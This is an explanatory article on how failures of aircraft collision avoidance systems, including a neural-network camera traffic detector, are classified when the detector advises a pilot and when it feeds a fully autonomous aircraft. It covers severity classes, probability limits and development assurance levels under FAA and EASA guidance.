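# Pilot advisory or full autonomy in AI collision avoidance: how the pilot's role changes the classification of failures

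## How aircraft avoid collisions and how failures are classified

An airborne collision avoidance system detects nearby aircraft and helps its own aircraft avoid them. On today's airliners, a computer predicts a likely collision and recommends a manoeuvre, which a pilot then flies. Developers are now adding detectors built on neural networks, which learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a detector can warn a pilot, who decides what to do, or send its output to a flight computer that manoeuvres the aircraft automatically. Before an aviation authority approves either kind of system, engineers must list the ways it can fail and classify each failure by how severe its consequences could be. The classification depends partly on the pilot, who may prevent a collision after noticing a fault if there is time to act. The same fault can therefore be classified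 differently depending on whether the system advises a pilot or acts by itself.

### The layers that keep aircraft apart

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation, divides collision prevention into three layers. The first is planning, for which Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the example of eastbound flights at odd altitudes and westbound flights at even ones. The second is air traffic control, in which controllers instruct pilots to keep their aircraft a minimum distance apart. The third is collision avoidance, which includes the warning systems on board and is the last resort when planning and control have both failed.

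The pilot's own lookout, called "see and avoid", runs alongside these layers and is the main protection near an airfield that has no controller. The pilot scans the sky and manoeuvres to avoid any aircraft on a course that could end in collision. EUROCONTROL notes that this can fail even when the pilot sees the other aircraft, because the pilot may see it too late or misjudge its motion, or it may turn the wrong way. Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions at about one in 650 million flight hours for jet transport aircraft, and at about one in 4 million for general aviation in the United States (private flying and most other flying outside the airlines). They attribute the difference partly to reliance on lookout, dense traffic near airports and the scarcity of collision avoidance equipment in small cockpits.

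### TCAS II, ACAS X and cameras

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, is the established system on airliners. A European Union (2025) regulation requires it, or its newer counterpart ACAS Xa, on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers. TCAS II interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radios that automatically reply with the aircraft's identity and usually its altitude. It then projects both flight paths forward in straight lines. When the time to closest approach and the expected miss distance fall below set thresholds, the crew receives a traffic advisory (TA), which points out the other aircraft without recommending a manoeuvre. If the danger grows, the crew receives a resolution advisory (RA), which tells the pilot which manoeuvre to fly or avoid. TCAS II issues only vertical RAs.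 Katz and colleagues explain that the computer chooses an RA by simulating a climb and a descent, each beginning after an assumed pilot delay of five seconds, and picking the direction that leaves more vertical room. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that still gives the required separation. Two equipped aircraft coordinate over a data link so that one goes up and the other down. In simulations cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and by about 62 when both did and both crews responded.

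The ACAS X family, whose development the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded since 2009, replaces the rules of TCAS II with a table of numbers. Engineers describe an encounter as a sequence of states, each defined by quantities such as relative altitude, climb rates and the time left before the aircraft come too close horizontally. They assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA. An optimisation then works backwards from the collision and stores the expected penalty for every manoeuvre in every state. In flight, the computer looks up the manoeuvre with the lowest expected penalty, weighting the entries by how likely each state is, given imperfect measurements. Engineers model the pilot's delay as a probability distribution instead of a fixed five seconds. The table is not a neural network, although researchers have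 explored compressing it into one. ACAS Xa is the successor to TCAS II and, according to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), gives crews the same kind of protection with fewer unwanted RAs. Two other variants, ACAS Xu and ACAS sXu, serve uncrewed aircraft and can recommend turns as well as climbs and descents.

Neither TCAS II nor ACAS Xa can issue an RA against an aircraft without a working transponder. Some ACAS Xa installations can give a TA if the other aircraft broadcasts its satellite position, but many gliders and ultralights carry no transponder, and finding them takes a sensor such as radar or a camera. A camera needs software that can pick out a distant aircraft against sky, cloud and terrain, and neural networks can be used for this. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) examined a detector of this kind in *Concepts of Design Assurance for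 Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean. They classified the detector's failures both when it aids a pilot and when it is part of an autonomous aircraft. They chose this detector partly for its safety benefit and partly because it could make more autonomous aircraft possible. On uncrewed aircraft, such detection is part of detect and avoid (DAA), the function that replaces or supports a pilot's lookout.

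### Four ways to divide the work between pilot and machine

The least autonomous systems only give the pilot information. ACAS I, a simpler system related to TCAS II, shows the range, bearing and relative altitude of nearby traffic and issues traffic advisories (TAs). The pilot has to find the other aircraft, judge the danger, choose a manoeuvre and fly it. A camera-based detector that marks a glider on a cockpit display would leave the pilot with the same tasks.

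With a commanded manoeuvre, the machine also chooses the response. A crew that receives a TCAS II resolution advisory to climb only has to recognise the command and carry it out. The crew still holds final authority, and the FAA states that the equipment does not diminish the crew's responsibility for a safe flight. Information and commanded manoeuvres are therefore both pilot advisory, since a pilot makes the final decision and flies the aircraft.

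Under automatic response, the autopilot flies the avoidance manoeuvre and a pilot can override it. EUROCONTROL notes that TCAS II is not normally connected to the autopilot, though an Airbus function links the two. The pilot's role is reduced to noticing when the manoeuvre is wrong or has not begun, and taking over in the seconds that remain.

In full autonomy, the flight computer acts on the detections without a pilot's decision. An aircraft with nobody on board is not necessarily fully autonomous, because a remote pilot may still receive the alerts and decide what to do. EASA grades AI applications on a similar scale, from assisting a human, to collaborating with one, to acting autonomously.

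### How a functional hazard assessment works

A functional hazard assessment (FHA) lists a system's failure conditions and gives each a severity class. A failure condition is a way a function can fail, described by its effect on the aircraft, crew and occupants. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance for large aeroplanes, calls for an FHA early in a project, before any detailed safety analysis, and for updates as the design develops.

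Engineers start with the system's functions rather than its internal design. They list each function, such as "detect traffic ahead", and ask how it could fail. It might stop, work only in part, give wrong output, or act when it should not. They consider each failure across the phases of flight and in the likely weather, because a failure that hardly matters in cruise may matter a great deal on approach. They also examine functions in combination, since a single cause can disable two at once, even if losing either one alone would be tolerable. Then they account for anything that would change the severity of the effect, such as a second system that does a similar job, which reduces it, or bad weather, which can increase it. Finally, they assign the class, which determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously the developers must work.

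Under certain conditions, engineers can count the crew's ability to recognise and correct a failure as a mitigating factor when they classify it. The FAA expects the applicant to verify that the system gives the indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew has a reasonable prospect of completing the action in time. The engineers must also consider what happens if the crew does nothing or acts late, and they may not use crew action as a substitute for sound design. They do not calculate how often crews will fail, because the FAA does not currently consider this feasible. If the indication is recognisable and the action does not overload the crew, the engineers may assume that the crew corrects the failure. They therefore classify failures more or less as if the pilot either will or will not correct them, although real pilots respond only some of the time and at varying speed.

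### Severity classes, probability limits and assurance levels

The following table gives the failure classes for large aeroplanes, with definitions and limits from the FAA guidance. The letters in the last column are the development assurance levels (DALs) that usually go with each class.

| Severity class | Safety margin | Flight crew | Occupants | Limit per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
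| No safety effect | No reduction | No added workload | Inconvenience | None | E |
| Minor | Slight reduction | Slightly more workload | Physical discomfort | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significant reduction | Significantly more workload, or less efficiency | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large reduction | Distress or workload so high that their work becomes unreliable | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | 10⁻⁷ | B |
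| Catastrophic | Normally loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | Multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The limit is an average per flight hour. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the failure condition to occur over the life of the whole fleet by the hours the fleet will fly. A limit of 10⁻⁹ means about once in a billion flight hours. For minor failures the limit is only a reference value, and the applicant does not have to calculate anything. For catastrophic failures the design must meet the limit, and no single failure may cause the outcome. The FAA will accept a single failure as improbable enough only if the conditions that make it catastrophic are extremely remote, or if the failure is physically implausible.

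Probabilities suit parts that wear out or break, but software errors are present from the moment the code is written, and testing cannot cover every state of a complex system. Development assurance addresses such errors through planned, systematic work to find and correct them in requirements, design and implementation. The development assurance level (DAL) sets how rigorous that work must be, from E (least) to A (most). If a failure condition moves from major to hazardous, the failure must be a hundred times rarer, and the developers must usually meet level B instead of level C.

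The limits for small aeroplanes also depend on the class of aircraft. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) derives the catastrophic limit for the lightest class from accident history. Single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds (about 2,700 kg) had averaged roughly one fatal accident in restricted visibility per 10,000 flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 100,000 hours. The FAA assumed that such an aeroplane has around ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, giving a limit of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for each. Heavier aeroplanes have better accident records and face stricter limits. The levels below apply to a primary system, the one that normally performs the function.

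| Aircraft class | Typical aeroplane | Hazardous: limit and DAL | Catastrophic: limit and DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 lb | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁶, C |
| II | Several piston engines, or turbine power, up to 6,000 lb | 10⁻⁶, C | 10⁻⁷, C |
| III | Over 6,000 lb | 10⁻⁷, C | 10⁻⁸, B |
| IV | Commuter aeroplane | 10⁻⁷, B | 10⁻⁹, A |

Limits are relaxed for light aircraft partly to reduce cost. The FAA argues that this also saves lives, because many owners could not afford modern displays and warning systems under a single strict standard, and a demonstration programme in Alaska found fewer accidents among aircraft with this equipment. If a collision detector's failure could kill everyone aboard a light single-engine aeroplane, the detector needs level C assurance, the same level that a major failure requires on an airliner. The required assurance therefore depends on the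 type of aircraft as well as the severity of the failure.

A landing-gear light, which shows the crew that the wheels are down and locked, is a simple example of how the method works. If the light stays dark when the wheels have locked, the crew breaks off the approach and runs a checklist. This adds a little work and barely reduces safety, so an engineer would probably class the failure condition as minor. If the light comes on when the wheels have not locked, the crew lands, the gear folds and people may be badly hurt, which suggests a classification of hazardous. The same bulb and wiring can produce both failures, but only the first prompts the crew to check the gear. The second causes harm only if the gear is also faulty, much as an undetected aircraft causes harm only if it is on a collision course.

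### Missed, false, nuisance and misleading alerts

Classifications of collision avoidance errors often include missed, false and misleading alerts. A missed alert occurs when the system gives no alert although a threat is present, as when a camera-based detector overlooks a glider against a bright cloud. A false alert, also called a spurious alert, occurs when an error or fault triggers an alert without a real threat, as when the detector mistakes a bird or a smear on the lens for an aircraft. A misleading alert concerns a real aircraft but gives wrong information, such as showing the aircraft on the left when it is on the right, or telling the pilot to climb when the safe direction is down.

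Unlike a false alert, a nuisance alert comes from equipment that is working as designed. The other aircraft is real and the geometry meets the alerting rule, but the crew does not need the alert. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS produces many of these in busy airspace around airports, where some pilots are already keeping clear of each other by eye. An engineer who looked only for broken parts would miss nuisance alerts, but the FAA requires applicants to assess them as a form of unwanted operation.

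Engineers also separate indicated failures, which the system reports to the crew or to a higher-level system, from unindicated ones, which it does not. If a detector reports that ice has covered its camera, the pilot knows to look outside more, and an autonomous aircraft can switch to another sensor if it has one. Without that report, the display is blank, just as it would be if the sky were empty. A missed alert from a neural network may well be unindicated, since the camera and computer can both pass their self-tests while the network fails to detect an aircraft in the image. The FAA treats the loss of a failure warning as a separate failure condition, classified as major unless the applicant can show otherwise. If a failure and the loss of its warning would together be catastrophic, the combination must meet the 10⁻⁹ limit.

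## One traffic detector classified twice, as a pilot's aid and for an autonomous aircraft

Cima and colleagues kept the camera, software, weather and airspace the same when they classified their detector's failures in both roles. Any difference between the two sets of severity classes therefore comes from who or what acts on the detector's output.

EASA and Daedalean worked on the project from July 2020 to May 2021, after an earlier joint project on a neural network that guides landings. Daedalean was developing the detector as a product, so it had a commercial interest in the result. EASA announced the findings as a 136-page report and released a public version, from which the partners had removed confidential material. In January 2024 Cima and colleagues reissued the public version with an appendix on graphics processors, but the hazard assessment comes from the original project.

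Cima and colleagues state in a disclaimer that the assessment is not binding advice and should raise no expectations of future approval. EASA's wider framework for AI is unfinished. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists both its detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (November 2025) and the third issue of its AI guidance (June 2026) as proposals.

### The detector and its two users

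A camera on the aircraft's nose takes 12-megapixel colour images of the sky ahead. Cima and colleagues consider only one camera, although they expect a real installation to have several for a wider view and redundancy. Conventional software masks any part of the aircraft in the picture, standardises the colour values and cuts the image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A convolutional neural network, a type widely used for images, then draws a box around anything in each tile that it identifies as an aircraft. It labels each box with a category, such as helicopter or drone, and a confidence value between 0 and 1. The network processes each image independently of earlier ones.

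A tracker supplies that memory, using conventional software to link detections in successive images into tracks, each of which should correspond to one aircraft. A new detection starts a tentative track, which the system outputs only after the tracker has confirmed it. If the network misses the aircraft in some images, the tracker can extrapolate the track from the aircraft's earlier motion. One wrong result from the network therefore does not necessarily cause a missed or false alert. Cima and colleagues kept machine learning out of the tracker to make the safety analysis easier.

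The system outputs a list of tracks at a steady rate, for example once a second. The list gives each detected aircraft's category, size, relative position and time to collision, with the uncertainty of these values. The system also reports its own health. The aircraft's existing detect and avoid (DAA) system then merges the tracks with data from other equipment, such as TCAS. The camera supplements that equipment, but if TCAS is the only other sensor, only the camera can detect an aircraft without a transponder.

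For both roles, the assessment assumes flight in good visibility, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, in airspace of classes D to G, where controllers are not responsible for keeping visual flights apart from one another. It covers commuter-class aeroplanes, helicopters and electric aircraft that take off vertically. Below 300 feet (about 90 metres) above the ground, the system suppresses its output and indicates that it is doing so, because vehicles and parked aircraft could set off alerts.

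In the advisory role, a cockpit display shows the tracks with different symbols from those used for TCAS traffic. It can also show a small picture of each detected aircraft, which helps the pilot find the aircraft outside and confirm the detection is correct.

In the autonomous role, the tracks go to a flight guidance computer. The computer doesn't need the pictures, but it does need the health reports, because it must act to restore the safety margin when a fault or poor light degrades the detector. Cima and colleagues did not assess an automatic response that a pilot can override, so their classes for full autonomy may not apply to it.

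### The severity classes in each role

Cima and colleagues divide the task into five functions: detecting aircraft, tracking them, monitoring the system, exchanging data with the rest of the aircraft, and predicting and avoiding collisions. They list eleven failure conditions for the advisory role and six for the autonomous one. None of these falls under predicting and avoiding collisions. The assessment therefore covers failures that leave a pilot or flight computer with missing or wrong data, but not those in which a computer receives good data and chooses the wrong manoeuvre.

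The table below matches the failures that occur in both roles. "Misleading" means that the output is wrong and the system does not flag the error.

| Failure condition | Threat present? | Pilot advisory | Full autonomy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicated loss of detection | No | Minor | Minor | None |
| Indicated loss of detection | Yes | Minor | Hazardous | Two classes |
| Unindicated loss of detection | No | Major | Hazardous | One class |
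| Unindicated loss of detection | Yes | Hazardous | Catastrophic | One class |
| Erroneous output, detected | Not specified | Minor | Hazardous | Two classes |
| Misleading output | No | Major | Catastrophic | Two classes |
| Misleading output | Yes | Hazardous | Catastrophic | One class |

Cima and colleagues classify indicated loss in the advisory role the same way whether or not a threat is present. The presence of a threat also doesn't change their class for misleading output in the autonomous role. They don't rate any advisory failure as catastrophic or any autonomous failure as major.

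Five further failure conditions appear only in the advisory role, mostly because they concern the cockpit display.

| Advisory-only failure condition | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System keeps running below 300 ft | Major | Ground traffic can cause false alerts, adding workload during take-off or landing |
| Video link to the display lost | Minor | Slightly more workload |
| Misleading video on the display | Minor | Slightly more workload |
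| Traffic data missing from the display | Major | Smaller safety margin and more workload; air traffic control may not catch the conflict |
| Traffic data displayed incorrectly | Major | Smaller safety margin and more workload; air traffic control may not catch the conflict |

The system could also wrongly suppress its output above 300 feet, which is the opposite of the fault in the top row. This fault has no separate entry. Cima and colleagues treat it as an unindicated loss, since the pilot would see no traffic in either case.

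### How the pilot keeps the advisory classes low

A pilot who learns that the detector has failed can go back to searching the sky without it. Cima and colleagues expect an alert and a flight-manual procedure to prompt this, and they rate the failure minor based on its effect on workload and the safety margin. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for small category VCA (SC-VTOL + MOC)* (2024), a collection of requirements and accepted methods for small vertical take-off aircraft, supports relying on the pilot's response under conditions like the FAA's. The response must not need exceptional skill or strength, and it must appear in the flight manual unless it is normal airmanship.

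If the loss is not indicated, nothing prompts the pilot to act, and Cima and colleagues say only that the crew "may notice" the malfunction in time to recover. They rate the loss major if there is no threat, because the safety margin has shrunk and air traffic control may not be there to detect a conflict. They rate it hazardous if a threat is present, because both the crew and other systems may fail to detect the other aircraft in time.

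An unindicated loss with another aircraft on a collision course can end in a mid-air collision, so it can be rated hazardous rather than catastrophic only if the pilot will usually see the other aircraft and avoid it. For vertical take-off aircraft in the "Enhanced" category, which includes those that carry passengers commercially, EASA defines a failure as catastrophic if engineers expect it to kill even one person. A hazardous failure may seriously injure a passenger, but engineers must not reasonably expect a death. The advisory classes for unindicated failures therefore depend on the pilot's lookout, even though the detector is there because lookout sometimes fails.

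In the advisory list, Cima and colleagues leave false alerts mainly to the separate certification rules for cockpit alerts. They classify only the false alerts that result when the system keeps running below 300 feet. They rate that failure major because the alerts would distract the crew during take-off or landing, some of the busiest parts of a flight.

### Why the same failures are worse without a pilot

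If an autonomous aircraft's detector fails without an alert, the aircraft may have no way to find another aircraft that lacks a transponder, because nobody is looking outside. Cima and colleagues rate this failure hazardous even when no other aircraft is nearby, because it leaves the aircraft "one external event" (the arrival of another aircraft on a collision course) away from catastrophe. If the other aircraft is already there, they rate the failure catastrophic, and they don't assume that air traffic control or the other aircraft's equipment will prevent the collision.

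An aircraft with a pilot is also one external event away from danger after an unindicated loss. Cima and colleagues nevertheless rate that loss major rather than hazardous, only because the pilot may still see the other aircraft.

Misleading output is catastrophic for the autonomous aircraft even without a threat, because the flight computer might command the aircraft to pitch down close to the ground. Suppose the detector reports a nonexistent aircraft slightly above and ahead, and the computer commands a descent to avoid it. From 300 feet, an aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per minute reaches the ground in 18 seconds. A pilot with the same false track on the display would see the ground approaching and could choose not to descend.

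False detections therefore matter much more in the autonomous role. Elsewhere in their report, Cima and colleagues suggest that missing a real aircraft might be more critical than reporting one that is not there. Their classes for a pilot's display fit this view, but under full autonomy both errors can be catastrophic. A developer could not make an autonomous system safe simply by lowering the confidence needed for a detection, because this would reduce misses but increase false tracks.

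### Uneven steps and some doubtful classes

Removing the pilot raises the severity of some failures more than others. An indicated loss of detection stays minor when there is no threat, because a pilot and a flight computer both have time to respond. When there is a threat, removing the pilot raises the same failure from minor to hazardous, because a warned pilot can look for the other aircraft, while a flight computer may have no other sensor that can detect it. With a threat present, a warning therefore reduces the severity of losing detection more in the advisory role, from hazardous to minor, than in the autonomous one, from catastrophic to hazardous.

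The classes for detected errors are harder to explain. A flight computer can ignore traffic data that is flagged as wrong, which leaves it in much the same position as when the detector is known to have stopped. Cima and colleagues rate both failures minor when the detector aids a pilot. For the autonomous aircraft, they rate the detected error hazardous, again because one external event could make it catastrophic, but they rate an indicated loss without a threat minor, even though the same event could follow it. They may have been allowing for a computer that acts on the wrong data before the error is detected, but they do not give this reason.

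Two advisory failures have similarly mismatched classes. Misleading guidance with a threat present is classified as hazardous, while incorrectly displayed traffic data is only major. Yet the pilot might see the same wrong picture whether the error arose in the tracker or on the way to the display. Cima and colleagues do not classify the display failure separately with and without a threat, and they justify its class with the reason they gave for an unindicated loss without a threat. If they had separated the two cases, they would seem to need a hazardous rating when a threat is present to be consistent. The same applies to traffic data that is missing from the display.

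The autonomous list also lacks an entry for a system that keeps running below 300 feet, although ground traffic might then cause the computer to manoeuvre at a very low height. The catastrophic rating for misleading output may be meant to cover this case, since Cima and colleagues apply it to all phases of flight but apply nearly all the other ratings only "in flight".

### The six assumptions

Cima and colleagues base their classes on six numbered assumptions. They do not work out what would happen if one proved false, so the entries in the last column below are inferred from the classes they gave to comparable failures.

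| Assumption | Failure conditions that depend on it | Likely change if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A crew that knows the system has failed will be ready to look for traffic | Advisory: indicated loss; detected erroneous output | Minor becomes major, or hazardous with a threat |
| 2. The developer will provide an alert and a flight-manual procedure | Advisory: indicated loss; detected erroneous output | Minor becomes major, or hazardous with a threat |
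| 3. The crew stays as alert to traffic as it would be without the system | Advisory: unindicated loss; misleading output; missing or incorrect display data | Major becomes hazardous; hazardous becomes catastrophic |
| 4. The video is optional and does not affect the crew's avoidance decisions | Advisory: lost video; misleading video | Misleading video rises from minor to major, or hazardous with a threat; lost video may also rise |
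| 5. The host aircraft takes appropriate action after a failure report | Autonomous: indicated loss | Minor becomes hazardous without a threat; hazardous becomes catastrophic with one |
| 6. Neither air traffic control nor the other aircraft's avoidance system prevents the collision | Autonomous: unindicated loss with a threat | Catastrophic might fall to hazardous |

Assumption 3 affects the most classes. If pilots look outside less because they trust the display, an unindicated loss leaves nobody watching, and the advisory role loses most of its advantage over autonomy. The loss would then be hazardous without a threat and catastrophic with one, as on the autonomous aircraft. A reliable detector may make pilots more likely to look outside less, since they rarely see it fail. Experiments and accident records can show how well crews keep looking out, but Cima and colleagues cite none for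 this assumption. Their report excludes human factors and the methods for verifying each failure condition.

EASA requires applicants for approval to justify and validate every assumption in a safety assessment. It also warns authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advises them to ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For this detector, a developer would have to show that pilots who regularly fly with the display still find unannounced traffic about as well as pilots who fly without it.

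Assumption 4 conflicts with how Cima and colleagues describe the video. They offer the small pictures partly so that pilots can confirm a detection, and they call a zoomed-in image of an aircraft clear proof that the detection is correct. A pilot who learns to use the pictures this way may dismiss a real threat when the picture shows only cloud. The fault that Cima and colleagues consider could produce such a picture, because the system sends the wrong part of the image, with no aircraft in it. They could keep the minor rating by training pilots never to reject a track because of its picture, but the picture would then be less useful.

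Under assumption 5, the autonomous aircraft has a duty similar to the crew's under assumption 1. Cima and colleagues do not specify the "appropriate action". The aircraft might land, leave busy airspace or hand over to a remote pilot, but each takes time, during which another aircraft could appear. The minor rating for an indicated loss would be hard to defend for a design with no safe option within reach, such as an air taxi over a city with no free landing place nearby.

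Assumption 6 makes the classification stricter, while the others make it less strict. In practice, the other aircraft may have a pilot who sees the danger and turns away, or a controller may notice the conflict and issue a warning. Cima and colleagues exclude such help partly because they expect the other aircraft to face similar operating conditions. Sun or haze that blinds one aircraft's camera may well blind the other's camera or pilot too.

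### From severity class to failure rate

Cima and colleagues removed two parts of their analysis that build on the classification from the public version: the fault trees, which trace how component failures combine to produce each failure condition, and the development assurance levels (DALs) assigned to the components. Readers can still use the published EASA and FAA limits to work out what each class would require of the function as a whole.

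In an unindicated loss with a threat present, the detector has stopped producing tracks, the monitor has not reported the fault, and a glider is approaching on a collision course. This is hazardous in the advisory role and catastrophic in the autonomous role. For a vertical take-off aircraft in the Enhanced category, EASA limits a hazardous failure condition to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour and requires level B assurance, while a catastrophic one is limited to 10⁻⁹ and requires level A. The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E*, the guidance for small aeroplanes described earlier, gives the same figures for the primary systems of commuter aeroplanes.

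If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each fly 1,000 hours a year for 20 years, they fly 20 million hours in total. Over that time, engineers would expect this failure condition to occur twice at the hazardous limit and 0.02 times at the catastrophic limit, which is roughly a one-in-fifty chance of it happening even once.

The autonomous design must also satisfy the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The camera, the computer and the monitor could not share a component whose failure would both stop the detector and suppress the warning. EASA extends the rule to common causes, such as one software error that disables two channels at once. It reports cases in which a development error in a level A item made all the affected equipment fail at the same time. A second camera with the same neural network would therefore protect against a broken lens, but both cameras could still miss a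 kind of aircraft that the network has not learned to recognise.

EASA gives every component the same assurance level as the function it serves, unless the applicant and the authority agree on another method. Under the default rule, the neural network would need level B for the pilot's display and level A for the autonomous aircraft. Cima and colleagues argue that the network, the tracker and the monitor that checks for unfamiliar images should together receive a high level, and that a separate safety monitor could not lower it.

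A developer might argue for a lower level because the camera supplements existing equipment and is therefore a secondary system. For secondary systems on commuter aeroplanes, the FAA typically asks for level C if the failure is hazardous and level B if it is catastrophic. The argument is plausible in the advisory role, where the pilot's lookout remains the main way to find aircraft without transponders. It is much weaker in the autonomous role if the camera is the only sensor that can find them. The gap between the two roles could then widen to two levels, with C for the pilot's display and A for the autonomous aircraft.

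For vertical take-off aircraft outside the Enhanced category that carry no more than one passenger, EASA requires assurance level C for both hazardous and catastrophic failures. The probability limit is 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for hazardous failures and 10⁻⁷ for catastrophic ones. Cima and colleagues did not assess such aircraft, but if their classifications also applied to them, moving to full autonomy would require a failure rate ten times lower but no higher assurance level.

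These limits apply to the combination of a lost detector and a threat, so the detector itself may fail more often. How much more often depends on how frequently threats occur and how long the fault stays hidden. Suppose, for illustration, that a threat appears once in 100 flight hours and that an unindicated loss goes undiscovered for one hour. About one loss in 100 would then coincide with a threat, so the detector could fail silently at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour in the advisory role and 10⁻⁷ in the autonomous role. These rates happen to equal the limits for an unindicated loss without a threat, which is classified as major in the advisory role and hazardous in the autonomous one.

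If the fault stayed hidden for ten hours instead, about one loss in ten would coincide with a threat, and the permitted rates would fall to 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. Finding faults quickly therefore allows a developer higher failure rates. EASA advises against designs in which a hidden failure becomes hazardous or catastrophic when combined with another failure or an outside event. It also prefers reliable monitoring to periodic checks by crews or mechanics.

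The calculation is different when all the equipment works but the network fails to recognise a particular aircraft. The closest failure condition in the assessment, though not an exact match, is misleading output with a threat present, which is hazardous in the advisory role and catastrophic in the autonomous one. A miss can happen only when a threat is present, so the relevant figure is the share of threats missed. With one threat per 100 flight hours, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows the system with a pilot to miss about one threat in 100,000. The autonomous system, with no other sensor, could miss only about one in 10 million.

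## How failures of today's collision avoidance systems are classified

The FAA regards TCAS II as a supplement to the pilot, who has the primary responsibility for avoiding mid-air collisions. *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017), the agency's guidance on installing the system, still classifies software that gives an incorrect RA or omits a needed one as a hazardous failure condition. This classification applies even though the pilot can look outside and a controller is usually watching too. Developers must write all software involved in generating RAs to level B.

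### The classes for TCAS II and ACAS Xa

EASA, the European regulator, had chosen the same class eight years earlier. Its *CS-ETSO Amendment 5 Change Information* (2009) contains the equipment standard ETSO-C119c, which classifies any failure of the TCAS II function as "hazardous/severe-major", an older name for hazardous.

Newer documents classify the ways the function can fail separately. TSO-C219, the first US equipment standard for ACAS Xa, classifies incorrect and missing RAs as hazardous and false RAs as major (Maggard, *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, 2023). EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023), a proposal covering both TCAS II and ACAS Xa, gives the same classifications and adds one for an indicated loss.

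| Failure condition | What happens | Severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Indicated loss of function | The system stops working and reports it | Minor |
| Missing RA, unindicated | A threat is present, but no RA appears | Hazardous |
| Incorrect RA, unindicated | A threat is present, and the RA gives wrong guidance | Hazardous |
| False RA, unindicated | An RA appears without a threat | Major |

The FAA also counts an RA as missing if it comes too late. All four classes match the ones Cima and colleagues gave the nearest equivalent failures of their camera detector in the advisory role.

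The missing RA is a recent addition to the American list. Earlier FAA guidance covered incorrect and false RAs, and Maggard links the change to accidents such as the 2006 head-on collision over Brazil between an Embraer jet and a Gol Boeing 737. The Embraer's pilots had not recognised that their transponder and TCAS were not operating, so neither aircraft received an advisory, and the pilots' lookout did not prevent the collision. Everyone on the Boeing died, while the Embraer landed safely. Under the 2017 guidance, pilots should get an alert in their primary field of view when TCAS or the transponder fails.

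Maggard reports that some applicants and some FAA certification offices still wrongly rate an unindicated loss of TCAS II as minor or as having no safety effect. The FAA lists the 2017 guidance as active and its later *Airworthiness Approval of Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems (ACAS)* (2024) as inactive. In Europe, EASA's *ED Decision 2025/017/R* (2025) introduced ETSO-C219a, an equipment standard for ACAS Xa.

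### How the pilot changes the probability limits

The FAA allows TCAS II to lose its function once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit for an unindicated missing RA is once in 10,000 flight hours in terminal airspace, the busy airspace around airports, and once in 100,000 en route. The same two limits apply to a false RA and to an incorrect RA caused by hardware. For incorrect RAs caused by software, the FAA sets no figure and relies on level B development instead. EASA's *AMC 20-15* (2011), the European guidance on installing TCAS II, sets the same limits.

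These limits are looser than the usual limit for a hazardous failure on a large aeroplane, which is 1 in 10 million per flight hour. A missing RA is allowed to occur a thousand times as often in terminal airspace and a hundred times as often en route. Maggard explains that the FAA allows this because the pilot's lookout and air traffic control may still prevent a collision. But these safeguards do not justify classifying the failure as minor or as having no safety effect. The pilot's help therefore relaxes the requirement for hardware but not for software, which must still meet level B.

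The FAA may be counting that help twice. As with the camera detector, a rating of hazardous instead of catastrophic already assumes that something else will usually prevent the collision, and the looser probability limit seems to assume the same.

The helicopter manufacturer Eurocopter noticed the mismatch between class and limit when EASA was drafting its own guidance. It asked whether the proposed limits meant that a misleading RA was not hazardous, despite the class in ETSO-C119c. EASA replied, in an exchange published in its *AMC-20 Amendment 8* (2011), that the limits covered the whole installation, including sensors, while the class covered only the TCAS equipment. This answer is weak because a wrong command is just as dangerous to the occupants when a sensor caused it. EASA also commented that TCAS is a "safety net", which is closer to Maggard's explanation. In its 2023 proposal, EASA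 states explicitly that it may accept a looser limit for a failure that remains classified as hazardous.

Eurocopter also asked why false and misleading RAs should have the same limit when they are not equally serious. EASA agreed that their seriousness differs, but wanted few false alerts because frequent ones would reduce the crew's confidence in the system. A harmless false RA may lead a pilot to ignore a genuine one later. The lower class for false RAs makes little difference to the software, because most of the code that could issue a false RA is also the code that must not omit a real one.

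### How often a hidden fault coincides with a threat

The FAA lets applicants assume that another aircraft could present a threat once every 10 hours in terminal airspace and once every 200 hours en route. They may use other rates if they have operational data. Suppose that the limit for a missing RA applies to the hidden fault itself, so that the system silently loses the ability to give RAs at exactly the permitted rate. The probability that the fault and an encounter fall in the same hour is then:

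- Terminal airspace: 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000
- En route: 1/100,000 × 1/200 = 5 in 100 million

For a fleet that flies 20 million hours, as in the earlier example, this would mean 200 such coincidences if all the flying were in terminal airspace and one if it were all en route. Most would not lead to a collision, because the crew, a controller or luck would keep the aircraft apart.

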